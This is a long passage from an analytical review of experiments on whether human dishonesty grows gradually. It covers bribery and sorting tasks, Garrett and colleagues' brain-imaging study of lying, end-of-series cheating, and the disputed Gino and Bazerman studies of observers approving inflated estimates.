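Bahník and Vranka (2022), in *No evidence of moral licensing in a laboratory bribe-taking task*, studied people who take bribes instead of giving them. Their 297 participants, mostly university students, sorted 200 colored shapes that moved across a computer screen. They were supposed to sort by color and earned 3 points per object. For each participant, about 30 objects carried a bribe of 30 to 180 points, which the participant could collect by sorting the object by shape instead. Taking a bribe cost a charity 200 points, worth a little under a dollar.

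Bahník and Vranka randomly assigned participants to one of three schedules. One group saw low bribes (30 to 90 points) in the first half and high ones (120 to 180 points) in the second, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw all sizes throughout. If refusing a low bribe gives people a moral license, the group that started with low bribes should have been especially likely to take the high ones.

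The control group took high bribes about 7 percentage points more often than low ones, while in the group that started with low bribes the gap was only about 2 points. The difference between the two gaps was in the opposite direction from what moral licensing predicts, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

To test the slippery-slope claim, we can compare people who saw high bribes after low ones with people who saw high bribes from the start. The fitted model estimates that those who started with low bribes took high ones about one percentage point less often, give or take roughly ten points. This suggests that the order had little or no effect, and it rules out an effect as large as the 30-point difference that Welsh and colleagues found with their math problems, or the 22-point difference in the opposite direction in the 2015 bribery figures.

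Bahník and Vranka suggest that honesty may be partly a habit. Participants refused most of the low bribes, and those who began with them may have kept refusing. Behavior in the first and second halves was more strongly correlated in that group (0.84) than in the group that started with high bribes (0.72). In the control group, participants were about 8 percentage points more likely to take a bribe if they had taken the previous one. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, and Bahník and Vranka accept that the weaker preference for high bribes in the low-first group may have been due to chance.

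The experiment is less relevant to small wrongs than it first appears, because the charity lost 200 points whatever the size of the bribe. Taking a low bribe was therefore as harmful as taking a high one. Participants also acted alone and in private, which could explain the absence of moral licensing, since Rotella and colleagues found none when nobody was watching.

### Why the results differ

Welsh and colleagues' rising pay increased cheating, the two-step bribery game reduced large bribes, and the order of the bribes made little difference in the sorting task. The experiments differ in several ways that might explain this:

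| | Math problems with rising pay | Bribery game | Sorting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses | The experimenter | A rival bidder | A charity |
| What increases | Pay for each false claim | The favor and the advantage it buys | Pay for breaking the rule |
| Can people refuse the small temptation and still face the large one? | Yes | No, at least in the 2015 version | Yes |
| Is anyone else involved in the wrong? | No | Yes, the official | No |
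| Effect of starting small | More cheating | Fewer large bribes | Little or none |

Differences in who is harmed seem unlikely to explain the results. People may hesitate to cheat a competitor twice but feel that taking a little more from a researcher's envelope hurts no one. But Köbis told the online magazine Broadly that people often regard bribery as victimless too, because they may never see who loses by it. In the sorting task, the victim was obvious, a charity that participants had chosen themselves, and starting small had no clear effect.

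The time between offenses doesn't explain the difference very well either. Köbis's point about quick succession would suggest that gradual temptation corrupts more than sudden temptation only when offenses are weeks or months apart. Yet students in the math experiment cheated more under the gradual schedule, even though they completed all three rounds in the laboratory with only minutes of work between temptations. Gradual temptation can therefore corrupt more without long gaps, although long gaps might still reverse the result in experiments where sudden temptation corrupted more.

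The social setting affects bribery. In another of the 2015 experiments, Köbis and colleagues told some of their 259 online participants that almost nobody invites the official on vacation. The odds of bribing were 2.3 times lower in this group than among people who received no such message. Telling people that almost everybody invites the official made no difference, perhaps because they already believed that bribery was common. The students who marked their own math problems, by contrast, had no official to win over and no message about what others did. But for beliefs about other people to explain why large bribes were more common in the abrupt condition, the gradual condition would have to make large bribes seem rarer than the abrupt condition does. The opposite is just as plausible, since a game that offers two ways to bribe an official may make bribery look routine.

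The habit explanation fits two of the three experiments. Half of the students in Welsh and colleagues' gradual condition cheated at the first opportunity and so practiced dishonesty, while participants in the sorting task took only about a quarter of the low bribes and so mostly practiced refusing. Small temptations might therefore make people more likely to act dishonestly later if they give in, and less likely if they resist. The bribery game doesn't fit this explanation, because almost two-thirds of the students in the 2015 version gave the banquet, yet the large bribe was still less common than in the direct version.

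A better explanation for the different results is that a player who refuses to give the banquet never gets to give the vacation, whereas a student who reports an honest score in the first two rounds of the math experiment can still cheat in the third. This alone would make the results differ, and so would the smaller gain from the vacation once the banquet has already won some of the ties.

The steps also differ in kind. Claiming an unsolved problem for $2.50 is the same act as claiming one for 25 cents, and the same excuse applies to both. But a banquet is common business hospitality, and Köbis and colleagues call it "ambiguous corruption" because it is often legal, while the private vacation is plainly a bribe. A player who moves from one to the other crosses a visible line. If slippery slopes depend on having no such line, as Hartson and Sherman's account suggests, a two-step bribery game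 is a poor test of them.

There is less evidence for a slippery slope than the number of published experiments suggests. Three of the six experiments that Reeck and Ariely report, including the one on gradual change, reanalyze data from earlier publications and so add no new participants.

A modified bribery game could test these explanations together. Every player could give the vacation, whatever they had done before, and the last step would be equally profitable in both conditions. Another group would move up to the vacation in smaller steps, from a lunch to a dinner, a banquet and a weekend trip. Suppose this group gave the vacation more often than players in the abrupt condition, and players who went straight from banquet to vacation gave it less often than those in the abrupt condition. The size of the steps would then explain why one experiment found more corruption with gradual temptation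 and the other found more with sudden temptation.

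## Repeated lying and the brain-imaging study of adaptation

Dishonesty may also grow when the temptation stays the same. Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro, Dan Ariely and Tali Sharot (2016) tested this by giving people 60 chances in a row to lie under the same rules. They also scanned some participants' brains for signs that the emotional response to lying fades with repetition.

Their hypothesis, that discomfort at lying might fade with repetition, came from research on adaptation. When people see the same unpleasant pictures repeatedly, they rate them as less upsetting. The amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain that reacts to emotional events, also responds less strongly.

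Garrett and colleagues cite a 1964 report by Schachter and Latané as evidence that discomfort restrains cheating. Students who responded to a drug that dampens bodily arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. However, this comparison leaves out students who took the drug but didn't respond to it, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than the drug.

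### The adviser and the coin jar

The experiment used the adviser form of the coin-jar task. Participants first met their partner, who was actually an accomplice of the experimenters. They saw each jar for three seconds before sending advice to the partner, who then supposedly submitted an estimate for both of them.

The experimenters then told the adviser privately that every jar held between £15 and £35, and that accuracy would not always determine their pay, although the partner would continue to think it did. The rules changed from block to block:

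| Block | The adviser earns most if the partner's estimate is | The partner earns most if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Accurate | Accurate |
| Lying helps the adviser and hurts the partner | Too high | Accurate |
| Lying helps both | Too high | Too high |
| Lying hurts the adviser and helps the partner | Accurate | Too high |

Every participant completed all four blocks, in an order that varied between participants. Each block showed the same 30 jars twice, for a total of 60 trials. Nobody could gain from lying in the baseline block, so the advice there shows what the participant believed about each jar. For any trial in another block,

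dishonesty = advice for this jar − average advice for the same jar in the baseline block

The subtraction removes a person's tendency to misjudge a particular jar, but not the random variation in their guesses, so even a completely honest adviser's scores will scatter around zero.

Garrett and colleagues also tried to prevent participants from getting used to the money. They told participants that the stakes would vary randomly from trial to trial, that nobody would see results during the task, and that one randomly chosen trial would determine their pay. In fact, everyone received the same pay.

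### Whose lies grew

The analysis included 55 people, 25 of whom did the task in a scanner. On average, they overstated the amount of money by £7.11 when this helped them at their partner's expense and by £12.84 when it helped both. When lying would have cost them money, they were almost honest, with an average of −£0.16.

The researchers measured growth by fitting a line to each person's dishonesty across the 60 trials of a block. Lies grew when they helped the adviser, whether the partner lost (t = 3.38, p = 0.001) or gained (t = 2.25, p = 0.03). They did not grow when lying cost the adviser money (t = −0.27, p = 0.79), but hardly anyone lied under that rule, so there was little lying to escalate.

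A follow-up experiment with another 25 people dealt with this problem. Lying now helped either the adviser alone or the partner alone, with no effect on the other's pay. People lied in both cases, but their lies grew significantly only when they gained from them. Garrett and colleagues also rewarded understating the amount in some blocks, and lies grew similarly, so participants weren't just drifting toward higher numbers.

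Fatigue or boredom should have affected lies for the partner just as much, so the follow-up makes both unlikely explanations. It does less to rule out learning, because advisers have little reason to find out how far they can push the estimates unless they stand to gain. After 30 or 40 exaggerations without complaint, an adviser may also feel more confident that the partner suspects nothing.

Some of the escalation may have been deliberate. When the researchers asked an open question about strategy, nobody in the main experiment and 12 percent in the follow-up described gradually increasing their lies for their own benefit. But when participants could choose several strategies from a list, 44 percent said they had gradually increased lies that helped themselves, and 28 percent said the same of lies that helped the partner. A list can suggest answers people would not have given on their own,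 so the true share is uncertain.

The published correlations make the growth in dishonesty look steadier than it probably was for any one person. They were calculated after averaging all 55 participants' lies on each trial, which cancels out most of the random variation in individual answers. These averages had a correlation with trial number of 0.66 when the partner lost and 0.83 when both gained. If every participant had the same weak trend, with a correlation of only 0.15 between dishonesty and trial number, the average of 55 people would show a correlation of about 0.75.

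The experiment has no abrupt condition, so it doesn't measure Δ. It can show that lies grow over 60 trials, but not whether those trials lead people to tell a larger lie than they would have told given a single chance without warning.

### Two ways to look for a fading response

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of activity in each part of the brain. Garrett and colleagues used a database of 11,406 imaging studies to choose which region to examine. They selected the areas most distinctively linked to the word "emotion", which were mostly in the amygdala. Using an outside database reduced the risk of searching the whole brain until something looked significant.

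In one analysis, they looked at whether a lie of a given size produced a stronger signal early in the block than late. They calculated

time-weighted dishonesty = (trials left ÷ 100) × dishonesty

where "trials left" counts down from 60 on the first trial to 1 on the last. A £10 lie scores 6 on the first trial, 3 on trial 31 and 0.1 on the last. The statistical model also included the number of trials left and the size of the lie as separate predictors, so a positive result for the product means that the signal for the same lie weakened over time.

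They found this when lying helped the adviser and hurt the partner (t = 2.36, p = 0.027, n = 25). When lying hurt the adviser, the result was in the opposite direction and not significant (t = −1.93, p = 0.066).

A similar pattern could arise without adaptation if the signal grows more slowly than the size of the lie. If a £20 lie produced only one and a half times the signal of a £10 lie, late lies would have less signal per pound because they tend to be larger, even if an identical lie always produced an identical response. A linear control for the size of the lie doesn't completely remove this problem. The problem matters less if individual lies grew only slightly.

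The other analysis tested whether a fading signal predicts the next lie. If *B*ₜ is the signal on trial *t* and *d*ₜ is the size of the lie in pounds, then

signal per pound: *S*ₜ = *B*ₜ ÷ *d*ₜ

drop in signal: *R*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ − *S*ₜ

growth of the next lie: *E*ₜ₊₁ = *d*ₜ₊₁ − *d*ₜ

For each participant, the researchers fitted the line *E*ₜ₊₁ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R*ₜ, where *R*ₜ is the drop in signal per pound from one lie to the next and *E*ₜ₊₁ is the increase in dishonesty that follows. If someone lies by £10 twice in a row while the signal falls from 2 units to 1, the signal per pound falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so *R*ₜ is 0.1. If *b*₁ is positive, larger drops tend to come before larger increases in dishonesty.

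The average *b*₁ was positive when lying helped the adviser at the partner's expense (t = 2.48, p = 0.021, n = 25), and not significantly different from zero when lying hurt the adviser (t = −1.53, p = 0.14). Because the drop in the signal comes before the growth in dishonesty, the result is more informative than a correlation between simultaneous measurements. But nobody manipulated the signal, so something else could have caused both changes.

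### The same lie on both sides of the prediction

The size of the current lie, *d*ₜ, is part of both the predictor and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if the brain signal contains no information about dishonesty.

For example, suppose the signal is always 1. If a participant lies by £10, then £20, then £10, the signal per pound drops by 0.05 between the first two lies, and dishonesty then falls by £10. If another lies by £10, then £5, then £10, the signal per pound rises by 0.1, and dishonesty then grows by £5. Larger drops therefore go with smaller growth in dishonesty, so *b*₁ is negative. If the signal is always −1, each drop becomes a rise and vice versa, so *b*₁ is positive.

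Scanners measure activity relative to a reference level, so values can be negative. Garrett and colleagues report that the average signal across all trials was not above that level anywhere in the region, under either rule they analyzed. The shared term could therefore have biased the result in the direction they found.

Dividing by the size of the lie also gives tiny lies great influence. The same signal produces a value 20 times larger for a 50-pence lie than for a £10 one. The researchers excluded trials with a dishonesty score of exactly zero to avoid dividing by zero, but a score of 50 pence may reflect only an inconsistent guess about the amount in the jar.

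As a check, the researchers ran the analysis 1,000 more times, each time pairing one participant's scans with another participant's behavior. More than 95 percent of these runs did not produce the significant effects found in the original data. This makes it less likely that the result came from a trend common to all participants, such as the brain signal and the tendency to lie both changing over the block.

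Whether this permutation test also accounts for the shared term depends on how the researchers swapped the data. If they divided one person's signal by another person's lies and then predicted that other person's next lie, *d*ₜ remained on both sides, and the test would have revealed an artifact that affected most participants. If they calculated the signal per pound first and swapped only the outcome, the two sides no longer shared a term, so the shuffled data would not contain the artifact even if the original data did. The published description fits either procedure. A more direct check would be to predict the next lie from the change in the undivided signal, with the size of the current lie as a separate predictor.

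The small sample is another weakness. Both main effects are about half a standard deviation, with 95 percent confidence intervals from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Even if the true effect were as large as the estimate, an exact repeat with 25 people would have about a 60 percent chance of reaching statistical significance. A 90 percent chance would require about 50 people.

The scans also can't show that adaptation is specific to selfish lies, because the researchers compared people who lied with people who mostly didn't. The people they scanned when lying would cost them money were almost entirely honest. In the follow-up, people did lie for their partner's benefit, but the researchers didn't scan them.

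### From the amygdala to a feeling

*The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016), a commentary in the same journal, describes amygdala activity as tracking a "gradual adaptation to repeated acts of self-serving dishonesty". We can conclude that people felt less uncomfortable only if we also assume that the signal reflects discomfort.

Psychologists call this a reverse inference, because it runs from brain activity back to a mental state. Its strength depends on what else activates the same region. Suppose that half of all tasks involve emotion, and that the amygdala responds in 40 percent of those tasks and in 20 percent of the rest. Seeing a response then raises the probability that a task involves emotion from 50 to 67 percent.

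Garrett and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and call their emotional interpretation speculative. They argue that a fading positive feeling is less likely than a fading negative one, because they found no similar pattern in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds strongly to rewards. They found weaker signs of adaptation in the anterior insula, which researchers also associate with negative feelings.

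*Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* (2018), a review of amygdala function, suggests instead that, in the same experiment, the amygdala encodes a moral standard and people tell larger lies as that standard weakens. The scans can't distinguish someone whose standard has slipped, and who may now think a £15 lie is acceptable, from someone who feels less discomfort but may still think it wrong.

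In *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, Shuster and Levy (2020) scanned the brains of 28 people as they chose between an honest message and a more profitable deceptive one. Brain activity differed between lies and truths in parts of the prefrontal cortex and the insula, among other regions, but not in the amygdala. This doesn't contradict Garrett and colleagues, because an amygdala response that fades over a session could disappear in an average across the whole session.

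Shuster and Levy also found that the right amygdala was less active when people stood to gain more from lying, which suggests an alternative explanation. In the jar task, larger exaggerations promised larger gains, so part of the weaker signal per pound might reflect the prospect of money rather than fading discomfort. Hiding the exact stakes from participants reduces this concern, but they still knew that exaggerating more would generally pay more.

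### Follow-up research

Nobody appears to have replicated the imaging result in the decade since. Ariely helped design the study, but according to its list of contributions, Garrett collected the data and analyzed them with Sharot. The problems with the 2012 paper therefore don't show that anything is wrong with these data, though they are another reason to repeat the study independently.

In the closest follow-up, *The role of oxytocin on self‐serving lying* (2020), Sindermann, Luo and colleagues gave 161 men a nasal spray containing either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo. Earlier studies had found that oxytocin can weaken the amygdala's response to fearful faces. The men then rolled a die three times in private and reported the results for money.

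The men who received oxytocin seemed to lie more, mainly in the third round, although they didn't lie as much as they could have. Sindermann and colleagues didn't scan anyone, so they can't show that the amygdala was responsible. The timing also only partly fits the adaptation account. The men took the spray almost an hour before the game, so if it had already dulled their discomfort, they should have lied more from the first roll.

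Research on brain responses to faces gives some reason to think a larger scanning study could work. *Emotion-specific amygdala habituation in treatment-referred young adults with antisocial histories* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the weakening of a person's amygdala response was more consistent across sessions than the response's average strength. Measuring change is therefore not necessarily less reliable than measuring the overall response. This may not hold for lying, because participants choose the size of each lie, while an experimenter can show everyone the same faces.

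*Cognitive load promotes honesty*, a 2022 article by Moritz Reis, Roland Pfister and Anna Foerster, suggests measuring skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, while people report private die rolls. This test would be cheaper than one that uses a brain scanner. If arousal did not decline as people kept lying, the adaptation account would lose much of its support. Declining arousal would fit the account, but people could also become less nervous because they grew more confident that nobody was checking.

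### Cheating at the last chance

Cheating doesn't always rise gradually when people have repeated opportunities. In *Cheating at the end to avoid regret*, Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015) analyzed more than 25,000 opportunities to cheat among over 2,500 people and found that the odds of cheating were almost three times higher at the end of a series than earlier.

Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat at the End* describes one of the experiments. Online participants flipped a coin at home and earned a small prize whenever they reported guessing correctly. Some expected to flip seven times and others ten. Reports of correct guesses stayed close to the 50 percent expected from honest answers until the last flip, when two-thirds of the seven-flip group reported a correct guess. If everyone who guessed correctly said so, about a third of those who guessed wrong must have lied.

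By the seventh flip, both groups had had the same number of chances to cheat, but only the group that expected it to be the last flip cheated much. The group that expected ten flips did not cheat much until the tenth. In another experiment, people reviewed essays and billed for their time while a hidden timer recorded how long they actually spent. They overbilled most on the essay they thought was their last.

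According to Kellogg Insight's *Employees Are More Likely to Cheat on Their Way out the Door* (2016), some participants who expected seven flips unexpectedly got an eighth. Cheating rose on the seventh flip and fell again on the eighth. If the seventh flip had permanently lowered people's standards, or if they had run out of self-control, cheating should have stayed high. Effron and colleagues attribute the rise on the seventh flip to people expecting to regret passing up a last chance.

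This is good evidence that expectations about the future affect cheating, but weak evidence against adaptation. Someone who guesses honestly will be wrong only three or four times in seven flips, and most participants didn't lie on those occasions, so they had little dishonesty to get used to. The jar task offered 60 opportunities to lie in each block, and participants used many of them.

A last-minute jump can't explain the growth in the jar task either. If dishonesty had been constant for 59 trials and higher only on the 60th, its correlation with trial number would have been at most 0.22, well below the 0.66 and 0.83 that Garrett and colleagues report. The last trial was also no more likely than any other to determine a participant's pay. Effron and colleagues suggest that their effect may be limited to series of fewer than 20 opportunities.

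### Longer series of die rolls

The experiments in *Cognitive load promotes honesty* gave people many more chances to lie than the coin flips did, but lying did not increase significantly over time. Participants reported private die rolls while remembering strings of letters. In the first experiment, 40 people rolled 90 times each, and every roll counted toward their supposed bonus. The average report fell from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second, where honest reports would average 3.5. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.24 to 0.00, which almost rules out an increase.

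The second experiment tested whether the payment rule matters. For half of their 180 rolls, the 46 participants expected to be paid according to the average of all reports in a block, and for the other half, according to one random report. Reports did not change significantly over time under either rule. In a third experiment, with 66 people, one random roll determined each supposed gain or loss, and reports again did not change significantly.

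These results are evidence against a general tendency for lies to grow, but they test adaptation less stringently than the number of rolls suggests. In the first experiment, the average report started about 0.3 above the honest level, while constant lying could have raised it by 2.5. *Cognitive load promotes honesty* suggests that earlier letter strings may have interfered with remembering later ones, which might have reduced lying over time and hidden an increase. In two of the three experiments, people lied less when they had more letters to remember, but memory did not get significantly worse over time in any of them.

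Wu and colleagues found that lying rose throughout their 20 rounds only when one random round determined the pay. They suggest that this difference between payment rules explains why Garrett and colleagues found steady growth and Effron and colleagues did not.

The rise and later fall in lying when all rounds counted is less certain than it looks. Wu and colleagues forced their curves to start at zero before the first round, reasoning that nobody could have lied yet. But the lying rate in round one need not be near zero. Even if the same share of people lied in every round, the best-fitting curve of the type they used for the all-rounds group would rise until about round 12 and then fall by almost 40 percent.

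A separate test, which didn't use these curves, found that changes from round to round differed between the payment rules (p < 0.001). This is better evidence that the rule matters, but the test compares 20 rounds using only 76 people, and tests of this kind can produce too many false positives in small samples. The 2022 experiment, which had the advantage of observing the same people under both rules, found no such difference.

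The later experiments by Wu and colleagues provide firmer evidence that lying increased, because their analysis also fitted straight lines that could start at any level. Among students who received no basic payment, the share who lied rose from about 11 percent in the first round to 22 percent in the last. Among those who received 10 percent of their ideal pay, it rose from about 13 to 28 percent. Every round counted toward pay in both experiments, so this alone doesn't prevent escalation. In the better-paid groups, lying fell slightly overall, although in one group it jumped again in round 20, much as it did on the last coin flip.

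Cheating has also increased over the course of other tasks. *Beyond monetary value* (2024) used a gender-judgment task. Among people who earned points, the cheating rate rose from 27 percent in the first block to 63 percent in the last, and among those who earned money, it rose from 11 to 45 percent. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* (2015) reports more cheating in the second half of its task than in the first, as an earlier study had.

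| Task | Chances to lie | What determined pay | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about coin jars | 60 in each block | One random trial | Lies grew when the liar gained |
| Coin flips at home | 7 or 10 | Every flip | Cheating jumped at the expected end |
| Die rolls with a memory task | 90 to 180 | All rolls or one random roll, depending on the experiment | No significant change |
| Die rolls with a hidden record | 20 | One random round | More people lied |
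| Die rolls with a hidden record | 20 | All rounds | More people lied when poorly paid, but not when well paid |

Payment therefore explains only some of the differences. In both the jar task and some of the memory experiments, one random trial determined pay, but lies grew only in the jar task. Whether people could vary the size of their lies may also matter. An adviser who has overstated a jar by £6 can try £7 next time, but someone who has lied about a coin flip can't tell a slightly bigger lie about the next one. Wu and colleagues recorded whether people lied in each round but not by how much, so the rising rates in their study show only that lying became more common.

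## Whether observers miss misconduct that grows slowly

Auditors and inspectors have to notice when someone else cheats, and object. For more than a decade, the main evidence that people object less when misconduct grows slowly came from four experiments by Gino and Bazerman, which all showed a large effect. Bazerman has since withdrawn his support for the paper, because repeating one of the studies with the same procedure did not confirm the result.

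The original experiments are still a useful guide to what a convincing test would need. They were designed to distinguish observers who miss a problem from those who notice it and let it pass.

### Approving the penny jars

Study 1 had 76 participants, most of them students. They first spent 16 rounds estimating the contents of jars, knowing that they would earn 8 percent of each estimate that an approver accepted. They had therefore all faced the temptation to guess high before they judged anyone else's estimates.

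They then became approvers for 16 rounds, without knowing whether the estimates came from the experimenters or another participant. All the estimates came from the experimenters, who raised them from $10 to $14 either in 40-cent steps or in a single jump at round 11. The jars always held about $10.

Approvers earned 4 percent of every estimate they signed and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked the estimate one time in ten, and an approver who had signed it lost $5 if it was more than 10 percent off. Gino and Bazerman designed these rules to resemble the position of auditors, who can please a client by overlooking small infractions but risk a heavy penalty for overlooking large ones.

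An approver earns less on average by signing a moderately exaggerated estimate than a grossly exaggerated one, because the commission grows with the estimate while the penalty stays the same. An approver who knows that the jar holds $10 loses about 5 cents on average by signing for $11.20, breaks even at $12.50 and gains 6 cents at $14. Someone who considered only the money would therefore reject the moderately exaggerated estimates and sign the highest ones.

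From round 11 on, participants in both conditions saw the same estimates. Those in the gradual condition approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24 percent in the abrupt condition. If we treat approval as the final act, Δ is about 0.28 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.42).

The results for single rounds are harder to explain. In the gradual condition, only 26 percent of participants approved the estimate in round 11, but 61 percent approved the one in round 12, which was a cent lower. In the abrupt condition, approvals rose from 3 to 24 percent between the same two rounds. If observers miss small steps, the gradual condition should not have shown this jump, because round 11 was just another step of about 40 cents.

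Gino and Bazerman suggest that approvers may have been rewarding small violations, or may have become less sensitive to repeated ones. A simpler explanation could be the photographs, which differed from round to round. Approvals dipped again in round 15 in both conditions, as they did in Studies 3 and 4. If every group saw the same pictures, and the jar happened to look emptier in rounds 11 and 15, approvals would dip in both rounds without any change in anyone's standards.

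It is also unclear how much the approvers thought they were judging misconduct. Gino and Bazerman asked 36 other people to rate some of the same estimates, and the less accurate an estimate seemed, the less ethical they considered it (r = 0.43). That correlation is moderate, so many approvers may have seen a $14 estimate as a bad guess rather than a lie.

### Whether the approvers failed to notice

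Gino and Bazerman proposed that the effect arises partly because observers don't notice slow change. They compared this with vision research by the psychologist Daniel Simons, in which people often miss gradual changes to a picture. Because a gradual change doesn't draw attention the way a sudden one does, viewers have to compare the picture with their memory of how it looked before, and they often fail to do so.

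This may not carry over to misconduct, for several reasons. People looking at a picture usually have no record of its earlier state, whereas an accountant can open last year's file. Viewers also have nothing to gain from missing the change, while an auditor who depends on a client's fees may prefer not to see a problem. Most importantly, viewers in these experiments have to detect the change itself. An auditor only has to compare this year's accounts with the law, because whether they break it doesn't depend on what earlier accounts looked like.

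Even the jar task fits the comparison with vision poorly. The estimates appeared as numbers below the picture, and anyone who remembered reading "$10" could see that "$13" was higher. Participants could more easily lose their sense of how much money the jar held, since nobody told them the true amount after the practice rounds. The comparison seems more promising for misconduct that leaves no record and breaks no written rule, such as office jokes that get slightly crueler each month.

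The other three studies tried to find out what approvers believed. Their approval rates for the $14 estimates, together with those from Study 1, were as follows:

| Study | People | How approvers earned money | Approved, gradual | Approved, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Commission, with a risk of a penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | Commission, with a risk of a penalty | 43% | 12% |
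| 3, with incentives | 73 | Commission, with a risk of a penalty | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

In Study 2, participants approved estimates for 12 rounds and then made their own for the last four. The jars still held about $10. Participants in the gradual condition estimated $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the abrupt condition, so the slow rise seems to have shifted their idea of what $10 in pennies looks like.

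But participants' own estimates didn't shift enough to explain most of the approvals. Signing meant declaring the estimate accurate within 10 percent, so a participant could honestly sign for $14 only if they believed the jar held at least $12.73. In round 13, the gradual condition's estimates averaged $11.38 with a standard deviation of $1.70. If they followed a normal distribution, about a fifth of participants believed the jar held $12.73 or more, yet 59 percent had signed in the round before. Most of the signers probably knew that the figure was too high. Gino and Bazerman suggest that such people might sign but not exaggerate as much themselves partly because letting a false number pass feels less wrong than making one up.

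The participants' own estimates may not have been fully honest either. They earned 8 percent of any estimate within 10 percent of the truth, so someone who knew that the jar held $10 would have earned the most by saying $11. Both conditions had this incentive, but participants in the gradual condition had seen more inflated estimates and may have felt freer to add a dollar, as Gino and Bazerman acknowledge.

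In Study 3, half of the participants received a flat fee, which removed their financial reason to approve estimates. They approved fewer estimates, but those in the gradual condition still approved about twice as many as those in the abrupt condition, so the financial incentive can't be the whole explanation.

Gino and Bazerman also looked for indirect signs that participants weren't thinking about ethics. Those in the gradual condition took an average of 5.6 seconds to decide, compared with 7.4 in the abrupt condition. Afterward, participants completed 12 word fragments, such as "CH" followed by three blanks, which could become "cheat" or "chime". Those in the gradual condition produced an average of 0.96 words related to unethical behavior, compared with 1.34 in the abrupt condition.

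Gino and Bazerman conclude that approvers accepted slow change partly without being aware of it. But a participant who spotted the exaggeration in round 5, decided to sign everything and stopped thinking about it would also have answered quickly. Participants in the abrupt condition had just seen the estimates jump by $4, which could have slowed their answers and brought cheating to mind. The two measures may show how much participants were thinking about cheating, but they can't show whether participants knew that the estimates were too high.

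Study 4 is the best test of whether observers fail to notice misconduct that grows slowly. Approvers earned $1 whenever they correctly judged whether an estimate was within 10 percent of the truth, so they had no reason to ignore an inflated one. Those in the gradual condition accepted 19 percent of the inflated estimates, compared with 3 percent in the abrupt condition. They rejected the other 81 percent, so they usually recognized an exaggerated figure after a slow rise when they were paid to find it.

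Taken at face value, Studies 1 and 4 give a rough split of the effect between honest mistakes and knowing approval. If honest mistakes account for 19 of the 52 percentage points in Study 1's gradual condition and 3 of the 24 in its abrupt condition, they would explain 16 points of the 28-point gap. The other 12 points would come from people who knew the estimate was wrong and were more willing to sign after a gradual rise. The studies used different people in different cities, so this split could easily be wrong.

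Even an honest mistake about a jar differs somewhat from failing to notice misconduct. Gino and Bazerman leave open whether slow change keeps observers from perceiving what someone does or from seeing it as unethical. Better records would help an observer who hasn't perceived the change, but one who has seen it and thinks it acceptable could look at those records and still approve.

### What happened to the result

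In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino report who collected and held the data. He had taken part in a direct replication of what he called a representative study from the paper, and it had not confirmed the original result. He probably means Fong and colleagues' 2025 replication of Study 1, which is listed in FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s*, a page from an online atlas of replications.

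Bazerman's statement doesn't include a sample size or an estimate, so it's unclear whether the failure to confirm the result meant an effect close to zero or one too uncertain to interpret. Only the former would be evidence against the slippery-slope claim. Still, his withdrawal is more persuasive than the same verdict from a critic, because he had reason to hope that his own paper would hold up.

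The original data can't easily settle the matter. In his answers for the website's audit, Bazerman says that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he never had the raw data and doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the published results. Gino, the paper's only other author, has not contributed answers.

Without the data, readers can check only whether the published numbers agree with one another. Most do, but one test in Study 2 uses the wrong number of decisions. Seventy-four people made two decisions each, which gives 148, but Gino and Bazerman report a test on 200. Their result (χ² = 24.10) is exactly what one gets by treating the approval rates of 43 and 12 percent as 43 and 12 approvals out of 100 each. With 148 decisions, it would be about 17.8. The difference between the conditions would still be highly significant, so this looks like a careless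 calculation that did not affect the conclusion.

There are more serious reasons for caution about the data. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* describes evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. Harvard fired her in May 2025, according to a review of Bazerman's book *Inside An Academic Scandal*. Gino has denied committing fraud, and none of this shows that anyone fabricated data for the 2009 paper. Bazerman has also withdrawn his support for a 2010 paper with Gino and Lisa Shu on how people judge unethical behavior, again after a replication did not confirm the original result.

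After the failed replication, the four experiments no longer reliably support the claim that observers tolerate misconduct more readily when it grows slowly. The claim could still be true outside the laboratory. Unlike students who judge pennies for a few minutes, professional auditors can have long relationships with clients and earlier approvals to defend, and they also have to judge the executives behind the figures. These differences are reasons to study such settings, but they are not evidence for the claim.

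A larger version of Study 4 would be more informative than another repeat of Study 1, because Study 4 pays people for correct verdicts, which removes their reason to ignore what they see. Half of the participants could also see a photograph of a jar labeled with its true value throughout the task. If people miss slow change because it distorts their sense of what $10 looks like, the photograph should largely eliminate the effect.

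### Whether people expect small wrongs to grow

Observers might be less likely to miss gradual misconduct if they treated a small offense as a warning. Anderson, Ruisch and Pizarro (2023), in *On the Highway to Hell*, report four studies suggesting that people expect one immoral act to lead to others. In the first, participants judged either someone who behaved immorally after an inconsiderate driver parked too close to their car, or someone in a similar situation who did not behave immorally. They thought the wrongdoer was more likely to behave immorally in the future than to have done so in the past.

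The comparison with the past matters because a wrong act can reveal someone's character without changing it. If a colleague steals from the petty cash and you conclude only that they have always been dishonest, you should suspect their conduct last year as much as their conduct next year. Participants expected worse conduct in the future than in the past, so they seem to have believed that the act itself would corrupt the person.

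The other studies support this reading. Participants' expectation of decline depended on the person committing an immoral act rather than merely attempting one. Participants also thought that more serious offenses would become more likely over time, and their predictions were related to how much guilt they thought the wrongdoer would feel. Participants' beliefs about other people's consciences resemble the adaptation account that Garrett and colleagues tested with brain scans.

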